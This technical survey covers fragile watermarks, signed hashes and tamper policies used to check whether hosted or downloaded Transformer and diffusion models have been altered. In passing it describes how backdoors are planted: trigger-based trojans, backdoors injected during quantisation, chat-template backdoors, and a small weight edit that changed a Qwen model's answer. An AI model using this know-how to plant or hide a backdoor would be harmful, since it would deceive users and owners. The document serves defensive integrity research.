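# Fragile watermarking for Transformer and diffusion models

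## Fragile watermarks and the models they are meant to protect

A fragile model watermark is a mark in a trained neural network, or a record of how the network behaves, that changes when somebody alters the network. The owner checks it to find out whether someone else's copy still matches the original. The idea comes from digital images and video, where a fragile watermark breaks when anyone edits the picture. Researchers began to build such checks for neural networks around 2018, mostly for image classifiers, which assign one label to each picture. Many of the models that people now pay to use are Transformers that generate text or diffusion models that generate pictures, and much of the older work does not apply to them without changes.

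In the standard case in the literature, a company trains a model, keeps one copy and uploads another to a cloud provider, the host, which uses it to answer customers' queries. The company later wants to check whether the host is still serving the same model. One would normally check a file by comparing hashes, which are short strings computed from the file that change if even one bit of it changes. But this file is on the host's machines, and *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) points out that a dishonest host can report whatever hash the company expects. The paper also describes a motive for cheating. Compression methods of the time could shrink VGG-16, a standard image classifier, 49-fold with a loss of only 0.33% in accuracy, so a host could save storage and computing while still charging for the full model. An intruder who gains access to the stored file might instead retrain a face-recognition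 model slightly so that it identifies anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses as a chosen person, while everybody else gets the usual result. Such a hidden rule is called a backdoor, or trojan, and the glasses are its trigger.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI ran into a mild form of the problem with Kimi K2, a language model that many outside hosts serve. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* reported that performance differed from host to host and that there was "no easy way to check". The company published a benchmark for comparing hosts, and a fuller tool followed in 2026 with Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* lists the scores of the company's own service at fixed settings, such as 98.4 on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems over 32 attempts, so that users can compare them with another host's scores. This is a sensible way to catch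 a host that runs the model badly. Matching scores are much weaker evidence that the host runs the same model, because a backdoor would leave every score unchanged and careful compression might lower the scores by less than they vary by chance. Fragile watermarks are meant to check whether the model is the same.

### Embedded marks and recorded answers

Most watermarks for neural networks are robust, meaning they should survive whatever a thief does to the model, because their purpose is to prove who owns it. A fragile watermark should instead weaken when the model's weights change. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Models* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes robust watermarks, which verify copyright, from fragile ones, which verify integrity. *Cert-LAS* (2026) describes a robust watermark for text-to-image models. The owner adds a secret trigger to some prompts,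 collects the images that a suspect model returns, and claims ownership if they pass a statistical test.

The checker's level of access to the model matters as much as the watermark's purpose. In a white-box check, the checker can read the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that make up nearly all of a model's file. In a black-box check, the checker can only send inputs and look at outputs. The carrier is the part of the model, or of its behaviour, that holds the check. With white-box access, an owner can use the low-order bits of the weights or the order of the neurons as the carrier. With black-box access, the owner can use only the model's answers, and answers to ordinary questions make a poor carrier because a slightly altered model leaves nearly all of them unchanged. He and colleagues therefore search for sensitive inputs, whose answers change when the weights change slightly.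 The owner finds these inputs using their own copy of the model, stores them with the correct answers, and later mixes them into ordinary queries to the host. For language and text-to-image models, the equivalent is a sensitive prompt.

Sources differ on whether stored answers count as a watermark, since the owner puts nothing into the model. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) reserves "watermarking" for schemes that modify the model and calls stored answers a fingerprint. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) counts both as watermarking. It traces the field to fragile watermarks for digital media and to the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered imperceptibly so that a model gets them wrong. Sensitive inputs reverse this technique, since the input stays fixed while the weights change. The broad usage is also reasonable on practical grounds,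 because in both cases the owner holds a secret reference, and a mismatch with it means that the model has changed. Embedding and recording don't correspond neatly to white-box and black-box checks either, since some black-box schemes train their mark into the weights. "Fingerprint" has the further drawback that ownership researchers use it for evidence that one model descends from another, and such evidence should survive changes to the model.

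The difference still matters when choosing a scheme. An owner has to embed a mark before releasing the model, and Hu and colleagues note that embedding often reduces the model's performance. Recording the model's answers doesn't affect its performance, and an owner can do it for weights that have already been released.

Tampering is a change that the owner's policy forbids, and a benign change is one that it allows, such as conversion to a permitted number format. A semi-fragile mark should react to tampering and ignore benign changes. In *Semi-Fragile Neural Network Watermarking Based on Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues built a black-box semi-fragile mark that distinguishes accidental from malicious modification. The performance of any of these schemes is described by its detection rate, the share of tampered models that a check flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share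 of checks on an intact model that wrongly report tampering.

### Marks on text and images

Much recent work with "watermark" and "tamper" in its title is about marking a model's outputs rather than the model itself. For example, *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) presents Cocktail, a method that puts a robust and a fragile signal into the same text.

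A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution. Before each draw, Cocktail uses a secret key and some of the preceding text to colour every token in the vocabulary green or red, pseudorandomly. It then favours the green tokens by multiplying their probabilities by 2 − q and those of the red tokens by 1 − q, where q is the total probability of the green tokens. The new probabilities still add up to one, and each token's factor averages 1 over all colourings, so the expected distribution of the text stays the same. Cocktail repeats this for 30 rounds per token, some under a robust key and the rest under a fragile one. The robust colouring depends on only one preceding token, so an edit affects the colouring only nearby, while the fragile colouring depends on the whole preceding text, so an edit changes the colouring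 for everything after it.

The detector recomputes the colours and counts the green hits N for each signal. For T tokens and d rounds, unmarked text should score about Td/2 by chance, so the detector uses z = (N − Td/2) / √(Td/4). If both scores are high, the text is intact. If only the robust score is high, someone has edited marked text. If the robust score is low, the text has no watermark. Feng and colleagues tested this on text from two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-4B, using random word substitutions and rewrites that reversed the sentiment. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, Cocktail flagged 89.5 to 100% of the tampered texts, while four single-signal watermarks flagged at most 23.1%. Detection depended mostly on the length of the fragile window. In one comparison, the detection rate rose from 7.0% with a window of 40 characters to 88.0% with 200. Edits near the very end of a text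 remain hard to detect because little text follows for them to disrupt.

Much of the engineering went into deciding what counts as unchanged text. An earlier scheme, Bileve, signs the token IDs. When Feng and colleagues ran it, 91.1% of unmodified texts failed verification because retokenizing the delivered text gave different IDs. Cocktail instead assigns colours based on a normalized version of the text, so lookalike characters and extra spaces make no difference.

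None of this reveals a change to the model. The colours depend on the keys and the preceding text, and the detector does not use the model. A host could swap in a compressed or backdoored model and keep the same sampling code, and the detector would still class the text as intact.

Image watermarks have the same split. *Dual-Guard* (2026) pairs a robust provenance mark with a second mark that shows which region of a picture someone has edited. *MOLM* (2025) is harder to classify because it puts its mark inside the generator, in small add-on matrices, but the mark's purpose is to let the owner recognise the images. Watermarks are therefore better classified by which alteration should break them than by where they sit. A fragile model watermark should break when the model is altered.

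### From 2017 to the first surveys

The first watermark in a network's weights was robust. According to Xue and colleagues, Uchida and colleagues added a term to the training objective that wrote the owner's mark into the weights of a middle layer, and work on protecting ownership has grown since 2017. Work on integrity came a little later, with He, Zhang and Lee publishing the conference version of their method in 2019 as *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*. They tested it on VGG-16 and on networks of seven layers or fewer, for faces, traffic signs and small photographs, and reported a detection rate above 99.95% with at most eight sensitive inputs. They also guaranteed zero false alarms. For a deterministic classifier, this follows without an experiment, because the same model always gives the same picture the same label, so a different label means a different model.

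Later methods kept the general approach of He and colleagues, and Hu and colleagues group them by how they find their inputs. Some maximise a gradient, as the original method did. Others choose inputs near a decision boundary, where the classifier switches from one label to another, or inputs for which a set of slightly altered models give different outputs. Schemes that embed a mark in the weights developed over the same period.

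*A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (June 2024) covered nearly 20 significant works, mainly on image classifiers, and classified them by white-box or black-box access. The first checks for diffusion and language models appeared before the survey's journal version (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2026) was published in January 2026. *PromptLA* (December 2024) claimed to be the first integrity check for text-to-image diffusion models; it compares distributions of image features, whereas older schemes compare labels. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) made the same claim for language models in July 2025, and *RESF* followed in November. The literature on these newer model families is therefore about two years old and comes from few groups. *A comprehensive survey of watermarking techniques for copyright protection and integrity verification* (Liu and Xu, 2026) still listed a unified evaluation protocol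 and benchmark as future work.

### Three kinds of model

A convolutional classifier receives a picture as a grid of numbers. Its early layers slide small filters over the grid and record where each pattern occurs, and later layers combine those records into larger patterns. VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers followed by 3 fully connected layers, in which every neuron takes every output of the previous layer as input. The last layer gives one score per class, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The user often sees only the most probable label. Because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, an owner can start from an ordinary photograph and adjust it step by step to make the classifier's output more sensitive to changes in the model.

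A Transformer language model splits text into tokens and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each. A stack of blocks then updates the vectors, each block starting with attention. Attention multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. How well a position's query matches the keys of the positions before it determines how much of each of their values it receives. Attention computes softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. A feed-forward layer then processes each position separately, expanding its vector into a larger set of neurons, applying a nonlinear function and shrinking the result back to the original size. Normalisation layers keep the vectors at a standard size and multiply each entry by a learned gain.

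The model's final layer produces one score for every token in its vocabulary, often a hundred thousand or more, and softmax turns these scores into a probability distribution. The program running the model then draws the next token at random from this distribution. Dividing the scores by a low temperature before softmax concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, while top-K and top-P sampling exclude improbable tokens altogether. The program adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process, so a different draw near the beginning can change everything after it.

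Some changes to the stored weights, called function-preserving rewrites, leave the model's behaviour the same. Reordering the neurons of a feed-forward layer, along with the matching rows and columns of the matrices on either side, changes the file, but the model still computes the same function up to rounding. The same is true of folding a normalisation layer's gain into the next weight matrix. Convolutional networks also allow these rewrites, but Transformers have more places to make them.

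A diffusion model generates a picture by removing noise. During training, its network receives pictures mixed with random noise and learns to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise in it, subtracts some of that prediction, and repeats the step, commonly a few dozen times. Most text-to-image systems do this on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. The denoiser takes those vectors, the current latent and the step number as input, and an image decoder turns the final latent into pixels. The denoiser in the original Stable Diffusion is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the grid and enlarges it again, with attention layers that take in the prompt. FLUX and other newer systems use a Transformer. A tamperer can alter any of the three networks, so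 checking only the denoiser does not verify the text encoder or the decoder.

The same prompt can produce different images. *Cert-LAS* describes the model as a conditional distribution over images given a prompt, and the random starting noise determines which of those images appears. If the user can set the starting noise and the sampler adds no further randomness, the same prompt and noise produce the same image, apart from small numerical differences. However, many hosts draw the noise themselves instead of letting the user set it.

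### Quantisation and LoRA

Quantisation stores weights in fewer bits. The simplest form divides each weight in a group by a shared scale s, stores the nearest whole number, and multiplies by s again when the model runs. Eight bits allow 256 whole numbers and four bits allow 16, so almost every weight changes slightly. In tests by He and colleagues, which treated reduced precision as an attack, a fourfold compression lowered the accuracy of one of their photograph classifiers from 87.59% to 86.94%. Quantising somebody's 16-bit model without permission is tampering, but a host that serves Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6* in four bits is following the model card, which gives 4-bit integers as the native format.

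LoRA (low-rank adaptation) fine-tunes a model, or trains it further on new data, by training a small number of added weights. It leaves a chosen weight matrix W unchanged and adds a product BA of two thin matrices, so the layer computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension, or rank, of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The owner can keep the adapter in a separate file or add it permanently to W. While the adapter stays separate, the original weights don't change, so a white-box check that reads only those weights will pass the model even if it behaves quite differently. *MOLM* relies on this property to watermark images, using a key to select which adapters are active while the backbone stays unchanged.

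### Which assumptions carry over

Older schemes rely on properties of image classifiers that their designers seldom had reason to question: fixed outputs, a short list of classes, continuous inputs and spare low-order bits. Transformer and diffusion models lack most of these properties, though often for reasons other than their architecture. The first three depend on the task. A Transformer that labels traffic signs takes pixels and returns the same label for the same picture every time, so a check that relies on fixed labels still makes sense for it, while a diffusion model has no label to compare, even if it uses a convolutional U-Net. Spare low-order bits depend on the number format, so a convolutional classifier in 4-bit form would lack them too.

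Scale is a separate obstacle. He and colleagues needed an average of 3.2 seconds to make one sensitive input on a single consumer graphics card. But Bai and colleagues call it computationally prohibitive to optimise sensitivity over all the weights of a large language model, and maximising the gradient for even one layer requires second derivatives. Qwen-2.5-0.5B, the model on which Bai and colleagues tested their shortcuts, is tiny for a language model but has about half a billion weights, compared with roughly 140 million in VGG-16.

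One failure does come from the architecture. The method of He and colleagues picks a set of inputs that together activate as many neurons as possible, because changing a weight connected to a neuron that outputs zero doesn't affect the model's answer. In older classifiers, many neurons output exactly zero for a given picture. Language models often use smoother activation functions such as SwiGLU, whose neurons hardly ever output exactly zero, so the owner learns much less from counting active neurons. A Transformer that used such functions to classify traffic signs would have the same problem.

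| Assumption in older schemes | Transformer language model | Text-to-image diffusion model | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same input gives the same output | No, if the host samples; nearly, at temperature zero | No, unless the user controls the starting noise and the sampler | Task |
| The output is one of a few classes | No: each token comes from a very large vocabulary | No: the output is a picture | Task |
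| Inputs vary continuously | No: prompts consist of discrete tokens | No for prompts; yes for starting noise, where the user can supply it | Task |
| Weights are 32-bit numbers | Seldom: 16 bits is common, and Kimi K2.6 uses 4-bit integers | Seldom: 16 bits is common | Number format |
| The model is small enough for costly gradient searches | Seldom | Seldom: a full gradient also has to pass through every denoising step | Scale |
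| Inactive neurons output exactly zero | No, with SwiGLU and similar functions | No, in the usual denoisers | Architecture |

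## Deciding which changes count as tampering

An owner has to decide which changes to allow before choosing a watermarking scheme, because the same edit can be routine in one setting and a breach of contract in another. For example, quantizing a model's weights to four bits is harmless when a hobbyist does it to fit a downloaded model on a laptop, but a host that does it while charging for the 16-bit version is cheating its customers. The right policy depends on who checks the model, how much of it they can read, and whom they distrust.

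### Files, devices and hosted models

A user who downloads a weight file can check every byte of it. The user trusts the developer but not everyone who has handled the file since. As a model passes between teams and model hubs (sites that store models for download), an intruder could alter the weights slightly, build a backdoor into the network's structure, or hide code in the file (Google, 2025). Mihai Maruseac, who leads the AI working group at the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), mentions two real cases in the foundation's interview *Signing the Future* (2026). Security researchers uploaded malicious copies of Meta's Llama models to the hub Hugging Face to prove a point, and interns sabotaged other interns' training runs by corrupting a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model.

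On a phone, a camera or a car, the manufacturer usually does the checking and distrusts whoever has physical access. How much the manufacturer can read depends on the hardware. The copy in memory may be altered while the file in storage is intact, so checking a hash when the model loads would miss a later attack on memory. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026), which tests sensitive inputs for classifiers, includes an attack that flips at most five bits of an 8-bit model. Compression is also common on these devices because they have little storage and computing power. Wang et al., in *Intrinsic Examples*, put compression next to deliberate fault injection in their diagram of what can happen to a model after its owner hands it over.

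When a model runs behind an API, the owner or a customer checks it for tampering, seeing only its outputs and not trusting the host. The distrusted party can also be a licensee. In *PromptLA*, the publisher of an image model suspects that a licensee, who was authorised to use the model only unmodified, has fine-tuned it to produce harmful pictures. The licensee has the weights, and the publisher can only send prompts.

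### What a signed file already guarantees

With a standard hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to construct a second file that has the same hash. A user who has the right hash can therefore detect any change to the file, with no false alarms and no effect on the model. The right hash can be hard to get, because an intruder who can replace a model on a hub can also replace the hash listed beside it.

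Signing solves this problem. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which the developer lists every file's hash in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. The manifest can cover the configuration and tokenizer files as well as the weights. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. The user recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the developer's public key.

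Model signing is only partly adopted. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's hub, that signs models automatically during upload. IBM also signs models, but calls the feature experimental in *Signature verification*. In July 2026, Maruseac still described automatic checks by PyTorch and JAX, the main software frameworks for running models, as future work. Until then, users have to run the check themselves or trust the hub to do it.

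A valid signature shows that the named publisher released these files, but the publisher may have released a model that already contained a backdoor. A signature on an old version also stays valid, so a user who needs the current version has to check the version separately.

A larger gap is that many people run a different file from the one the developer signed. To run a language model on their own computer, they usually download a quantised copy, often made by a third party, in a format called GGUF. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained model weights. None recorded the compiler, processor type and settings needed to repeat the quantisation and compare the results, and the format has no field for them.

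The third party could sign the quantised file, but so could a third party who had added a backdoor. Repeating the quantisation independently would give better evidence, and Liu and Tsai showed that this often works. They took four repositories of Qwen models and reproduced seven of eight quantised files bit for bit on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs. To do so, they had to supply two details missing from the model descriptions: which tensors (arrays of weights) the publisher had kept at higher precision, and whether the compiler had fused each multiplication and addition into a single operation. Fused and separate operations round differently, so the quantiser sometimes picks a different scale for a block of weights and stores different numbers. In one test with fusing turned off, each of the four quantised formats came out identical on two types of processor. The model's perplexity,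 a measure of how badly it predicts text, went from 10.744 to 10.750, a difference within the margin of error.

Maruseac says that OpenSSF wants its next format to hold signed statements that one model is a quantisation of another. Outsiders will be able to verify such a statement only if it includes the settings that Liu and Tsai found missing.

### What a watermark could add

*A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* acknowledges that fragile watermarking and hash functions solve similar problems, but gives several reasons to use a watermark. It might show where the damage is, help to repair it, or work when the checker can't compute a hash. A watermark inside the weights also needs no separate signature file. For a fair comparison, watermarking should be judged against a slightly more elaborate use of hashes, in which the owner stores a hash for every block of weights and signs the list.

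Storing a hash for each chunk of a model takes little space. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights takes up 14 GB. Hugging Face already splits files into chunks of about 64 KB to avoid storing the same data twice. Hugging Face's *Deduplication* counts 312,500 chunks in a 20 GB file, so the 14 GB model would have about 219,000. The draft standard for the system, IETF's *XET* (2025), uses 32-byte hashes, so the whole list would take 7 MB, or 0.05% of the model's size. A hash for every 4,096 weights would take about 55 MB. Current signing software hashes much larger pieces. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing* makes one hash per file by default, or optionally one per 1 GB shard, which would narrow a change down to half a billion weights. Hashing individual tensors is only a possibility for future releases.

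Block hashes locate damage at least as well as the white-box watermarks do. If someone changes one weight, exactly one block fails its hash check. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* reports that a 2021 scheme by Botta and colleagues, which hides digests of weight blocks in the weights, misses some changes even though the checker can read every weight. Neither approach helps much after full fine-tuning, which changes nearly every block. The checker also has to read the whole model, because testing 1,000 of the 219,000 blocks at random has only about a 0.5% chance of finding a single bad one.

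Some watermarks also support repair by hiding recovery information in the low-order bits of the weights. One by Gao and colleagues uses 20 bits of every 32-bit weight, which is more than a 16-bit weight can hold. With block hashes, the user restores the exact original weights by downloading the failed blocks again. Hugging Face's *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification* describes a storage system that already rebuilds files from chunks, each identified by its hash. Embedded recovery would still be useful on a device with no connection and no space for a second copy.

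A mark inside the weights is convenient because it stays with the model when somebody copies it without its signature file. But a hidden hash gives no protection if a tamperer can compute a new one and hide that instead, so the owner needs a secret key, and then only people with the key can run the check. A signature in the file's header also travels with the file, and anyone can verify it. The survey's other objection to hashes is that an edited comment in the file would set off an alarm. The owner can avoid this by hashing the tensors without the header, as Liu and Tsai did in their comparisons.

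When the checker can't read the model file, block hashes don't work, so the owner has to judge the model by its answers. Recorded answers can also give some idea of where a change is. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-fragile neural network watermarking for content authentication and tampering localization*, hid location information in a set of inputs to a classifier and reported an average accuracy above 99.42%. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* notes that such inputs can't hold much information, which limits how precisely they can locate a change. When the checker can read the weights, signed block hashes should be the default, and using a watermark should require a specific reason.

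### Routine changes to large models

Engineers often alter large models for ordinary reasons. Some alterations change the file, some change the function the network computes, and some change neither but still affect what the user gets.

Most policies can allow converting weights from 32 to 16 bits, although this changes the file and, very slightly, the function. The rounding follows fixed rules, so the owner can also publish hashes for the converted version. Liu and Tsai repeated one publisher's conversion of a Qwen model to a 16-bit format on a different machine and got an identical file.

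Quantising a model to eight bits or fewer changes both its weights and its outputs. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* measured how often classifiers changed their labels when their weights went from full precision to between eight and four bits. On ordinary inputs, 21% of labels changed. On inputs from five fingerprinting methods, the share ranged from 19% to 66%, and for four of the five it was at least twice the ordinary rate. Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, had much the same effect. These figures are averages over mild and severe compression, and language models may behave differently. Still, a check that is sensitive to small changes will tend to react to compression too. If a policy allows some quantisation, the check therefore can't simply use the most sensitive inputs available.

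Merging a LoRA adapter into the weights changes both the file and the function. Loading a separate adapter changes the function but leaves the weight file as it was, so the policy must also specify which adapters may be active. *PromptLA* counts LoRA fine-tuning, full fine-tuning, and reverting to an older version of the model as violations. A model owner might instead allow approved adapters, or accept fine-tuning that comes with a proof that it stayed within agreed limits.

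Function-preserving rewrites change a model's file but not its behavior. For example, software may join the query, key and value matrices into one to run faster. An ordinary hash check then fails even though the model works exactly as before. *PromptLA* notes that a white-box check should remove such structural symmetries before comparing hashes, such as by sorting the neurons into a standard order. A rewrite also erases any mark carried by the order of the neurons. Policies can usually treat these rewrites as benign for a host, which may need them for speed. They have less reason to accept them in a downloaded file, since the user could have the original.

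A new sampling setting, system prompt (hidden instructions that the host puts before the user's message) or safety filter changes neither the file nor the function. But a new prompt or filter can change the service far more than a different temperature would, and it can also carry an attack. Liu and Tsai cite work on backdoors in the chat template, the file that determines how a conversation is laid out as text for the model, with the weights untouched. For a download, the signed manifest should cover the template. For a hosted model, the owner has to decide whether the promise to customers covers only the weights or the whole service, because a black-box check measures the combined effect of the weights and everything around them.

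### A tolerance for harmless changes

A policy can also leave some of the sorting to the check itself, as in the semi-fragile scheme of Yuan and colleagues for classifiers. The owner starts with the techniques used to make adversarial examples and adjusts an input X to minimise

Loss = L(F(X), T) + α · √( Σᵢ (Sᵢ(X) − Sᵢ(M))² ).

In the first term, F(X) is the classifier's output, T is the label the input should receive, and L measures the mismatch between them. In the second, M is a natural picture with label T, Sᵢ is the classifier's raw score for class i, and the sum runs over all classes. This term is small when the classifier gives X and M nearly the same scores. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* explains that the two terms balance closeness to the decision boundary against resemblance to natural samples. The number α sets this balance. With a small α, X can sit just inside the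 boundary, where a slight change to the weights flips its label, while a large α makes X behave more like an ordinary picture, so only a bigger change will flip it.

Yuan and colleagues report that the scheme detected malicious tampering with an accuracy of up to 100%, and tolerated fine-tuning, pruning and quantisation with an accuracy above 75%. If 75% tolerance means that one permitted change in four sets off an alarm, an owner whose hosts routinely compress models would soon ignore the alarms.

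The weight α is hard to set because it has to separate two groups of changes that may overlap. Suppose the classifier's score for T exceeds the next-highest score by m. A change to the weights flips the label when it reduces that difference by more than m, so the scheme works only if harmless compression usually shifts the scores by less than m and tampering usually shifts them by more. Four-bit quantisation can easily shift them more than a carefully made backdoor does, and then no value of α lets the scheme accept the quantised model and reject the backdoored one. Even when a good value exists, the owner has to find it by testing examples of both kinds of change, and the survey lists the difficulty of doing this in different situations as the scheme's main weakness.

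For language models, the distinction between harmless compression and harmful alteration mostly fails. Customers who complain about a host often suspect quantisation, which the scheme is designed to ignore. The scheme also tolerates fine-tuning, which *PromptLA* treats as a main form of attack. Compression is also sometimes the attack itself. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) presents QURA, a method that inserts a backdoor during quantisation, and describes earlier attacks whose backdoor stays dormant in the full-precision model until someone quantises it.

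Liu and Tsai found a more general problem, even with access to every weight. They compared untampered copies of a 4-bit Qwen model built with different software settings, measuring each weight's change in standard deviations of its tensor. The largest harmless difference was 2.36. They then altered one token's row in the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens, keeping every edit to 0.10 or less. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", though the attack failed on another prompt, "two plus two equals". The largest edit in a successful attack was less than a twentieth of the largest harmless difference, so a threshold on the size of the change can't separate tampering from harmless differences.

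### A policy for a 7-billion-parameter model

A more dependable approach is to list the permitted versions and treat any other version as tampered with. The licence for an open-weight model may let anyone modify the weights, so modification alone may not count as tampering. The owner can still reasonably forbid passing off a modified model as the original.

Liu and Tsai exactly reproduced all 339 tensors of a third party's 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from the published description alone. Their best attempt at the 4-bit version matched only 170. The owner of a model like this can therefore let anyone make the 8-bit version by a stated recipe, since others can check the result, but should allow only one 4-bit file, which the owner makes and signs.

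| Change | Weights file | Network's function | Class | Check when the weights are readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion from the 32-bit master to the released 16-bit format | Changes | Changes very slightly | Benign | Tensor hashes match the signed 16-bit list |
| 8-bit quantisation by the stated recipe | Changes | Changes slightly | Benign if disclosed to customers | Tensor hashes match the signed 8-bit list |
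| The owner's 4-bit file | Changes | Changes more | Benign for downloads; tampering if a host sells it as the 16-bit model | File hash matches |
| Any other quantisation | Changes | Changes | Tampering | No listed hash matches |
| LoRA adapter, merged | Changes | Changes | Tampering unless the owner lists the merged version | No listed hash matches |
| LoRA adapter, separate | Original stays the same | Changes | Tampering unless the owner lists the adapter | Hash the adapter and inspect which adapters are active |
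| Reordered neurons or joined matrices | Changes | Same up to rounding | Benign for a host; not accepted in downloads | Put the weights in standard order, then hash |
| New sampling settings | Same | Same | Benign within a published range | Read the settings |
| New system prompt or safety filter | Same | Same, but the service changes | Benign if disclosed | Compare with the host's published version |
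| New chat template | Same | Same, but the service changes | Tampering | Template's hash matches the manifest |
| Older signed version | Changes | Changes | Tampering if offered as current | Check the version in the manifest |

The last column doesn't help with a hosted model, where the owner has to record answers from each permitted version and accept a host that matches any of them. Each version added to the list gives a dishonest host another set of answers that would pass the check. An owner who relies on black-box checks should therefore keep the list short and require hosts to state which version they are running, so that the check can use only that version's answers.

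## Hiding a check inside the weights

Signed hashes are better when a checker can read the weights, but a hidden mark can still help when the weights are shared without their signature file or must contain their own repair data. Nearly all such marks come from work on convolutional classifiers. Writing a hash of the weights into the weights changes them, so the hash no longer matches. Designers get around this by removing the mark before recomputing the hash, or by computing a check on the leading bits of each weight and writing it into the trailing bits. They can also hide a known message and test whether it can still be read.

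### A mark that the checker removes

*Reversible Watermarking in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Integrity Authentication* (Guan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) adapts histogram shifting, a way of hiding removable data in images, to convolutional networks. Guan and colleagues first look for weights that matter little. Each filter in a convolutional layer produces one channel of output, a feature map showing where a pattern occurs in the picture. They run a set of pictures through the network, average each feature map to a single number, and sort each channel's numbers into bins. The channel's entropy is H = −Σ pᵣ log pᵣ, where pᵣ is the share of pictures in bin r. A channel with low entropy gives nearly the same number for every picture, so it probably helps little in telling them apart. In VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16, they use the 128 channels with the lowest entropy in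 a layer.

The next step turns the weights into whole numbers like the brightness values of pixels. Take the weight 0.0123456. Changing its first significant digit, 1, would alter the weight too much, so the method takes the next two, 23, and adds 128 to get 151. Suppose that 151 is the most common value in the layer and that 190 never occurs. Every value from 152 to 189 moves up by one, which leaves 152 empty. Each weight at 151 can now carry one bit by staying at 151 for a 0 or moving to 152 for a 1. Someone checking the mark recovers the bits by looking for 151 and 152, then moves the shifted values back. The mark changes a weight by one unit in its third significant digit, or between 0.1% and 1%.

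The owner hides a SHA-256 hash of the unmarked model in its weights. The recipient extracts the hash, restores the original weights, hashes them and compares the two hashes. The hash takes 256 bits, while a single layer of VGG19 held 88,474 bits in the paper's tests. Like any hidden hash, it needs a secret key to protect it.

Guan and colleagues tested five ImageNet classifiers and restored the weights of all five exactly. They measured how often the right label was among the model's five best guesses. For AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNet152, marking one layer changed this accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. MobileNet had the largest drop, from 76.8% to 76.2% with three marked layers. The scheme detects any change to the weights but can't locate or repair it.

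### Marks in transformed weights

*DeepiSign* (2021) hides a secret message in the weights, together with the message's hash. The checker extracts both, hashes the message and compares the result with the extracted hash. Since the hash covers the message and not the weights, the check detects tampering only if it changes the hidden bits. To make this likely, the scheme stores the bits in wavelet coefficients, which are weighted sums and differences of nearby weights at several scales, so a change to one weight affects several coefficients. It can hide about 1 KB per layer, and the paper reports no loss of accuracy on classifiers such as ResNet18 and VGG16. Fine-tuning will certainly damage the message because it changes almost every weight, but a small edit in the right place might leave the message intact.

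The same group addressed this with a different transform. Abuadbba, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *DeepiSign-G*, point out that the wavelet structure puts half of the coefficients off limits. They use the Walsh-Hadamard transform, which mixes every weight in a block into every coefficient. For four weights a, b, c and d, the coefficients are

(a + b + c + d)/2, (a − b + c − d)/2, (a + b − c − d)/2 and (a − b − c + d)/2.

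If someone changes a by δ, all four coefficients change by δ/2. A secret key decides which weights share a block and which bits of which coefficients carry the message. Abuadbba and colleagues hide bits in only about 1% of the coefficients and report near-perfect detection of five kinds of attack. In a larger block of n weights, each coefficient changes by only δ/√n. With 1,024 weights, that is δ/32, which may be too small to alter a hidden bit.

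*NeuNAC* (Botta, Cavagnino and Esposito, 2021) can narrow a change down to a block of weights. Its method is based on an image watermark from *Fragile watermarking using Karhunen-Loève transform* (Botta, Cavagnino and Pomponiu), which uses a secret set of axes determined by a key image. The transform expresses each block of pixels in terms of these axes, and some of the resulting coefficients encode a pseudorandom message. Adjusting a coefficient gives pixel values that aren't whole numbers, and rounding them damages the message. A genetic algorithm therefore tries many small changes and combines the best until the rounded block gives the right bits. NeuNAC does much the same with the low-order bits of weights.

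Gao, Yin and colleagues (2023) write in *Adaptive White-Box Watermarking with Self-Mutual Check Parameters in Deep Neural Networks* that NeuNAC lowers the model's performance and misses some changes. Some misses are inevitable with short messages, because a random change leaves all k hidden bits intact about once in 2ᵏ attempts. Searching block by block would also be slow for a large model. With 64 weights per block, for example, a model with 7 billion weights would need about 109 million searches.

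### Marks that can repair the model

In *DNN self-embedding watermarking*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2022) store recovery data in the 12 lowest bits of each 32-bit weight. According to Gao and colleagues, this method detects all tampering, identifies the affected block and restores part of the lost performance. Gao and colleagues' own scheme aims to find and repair individual weights.

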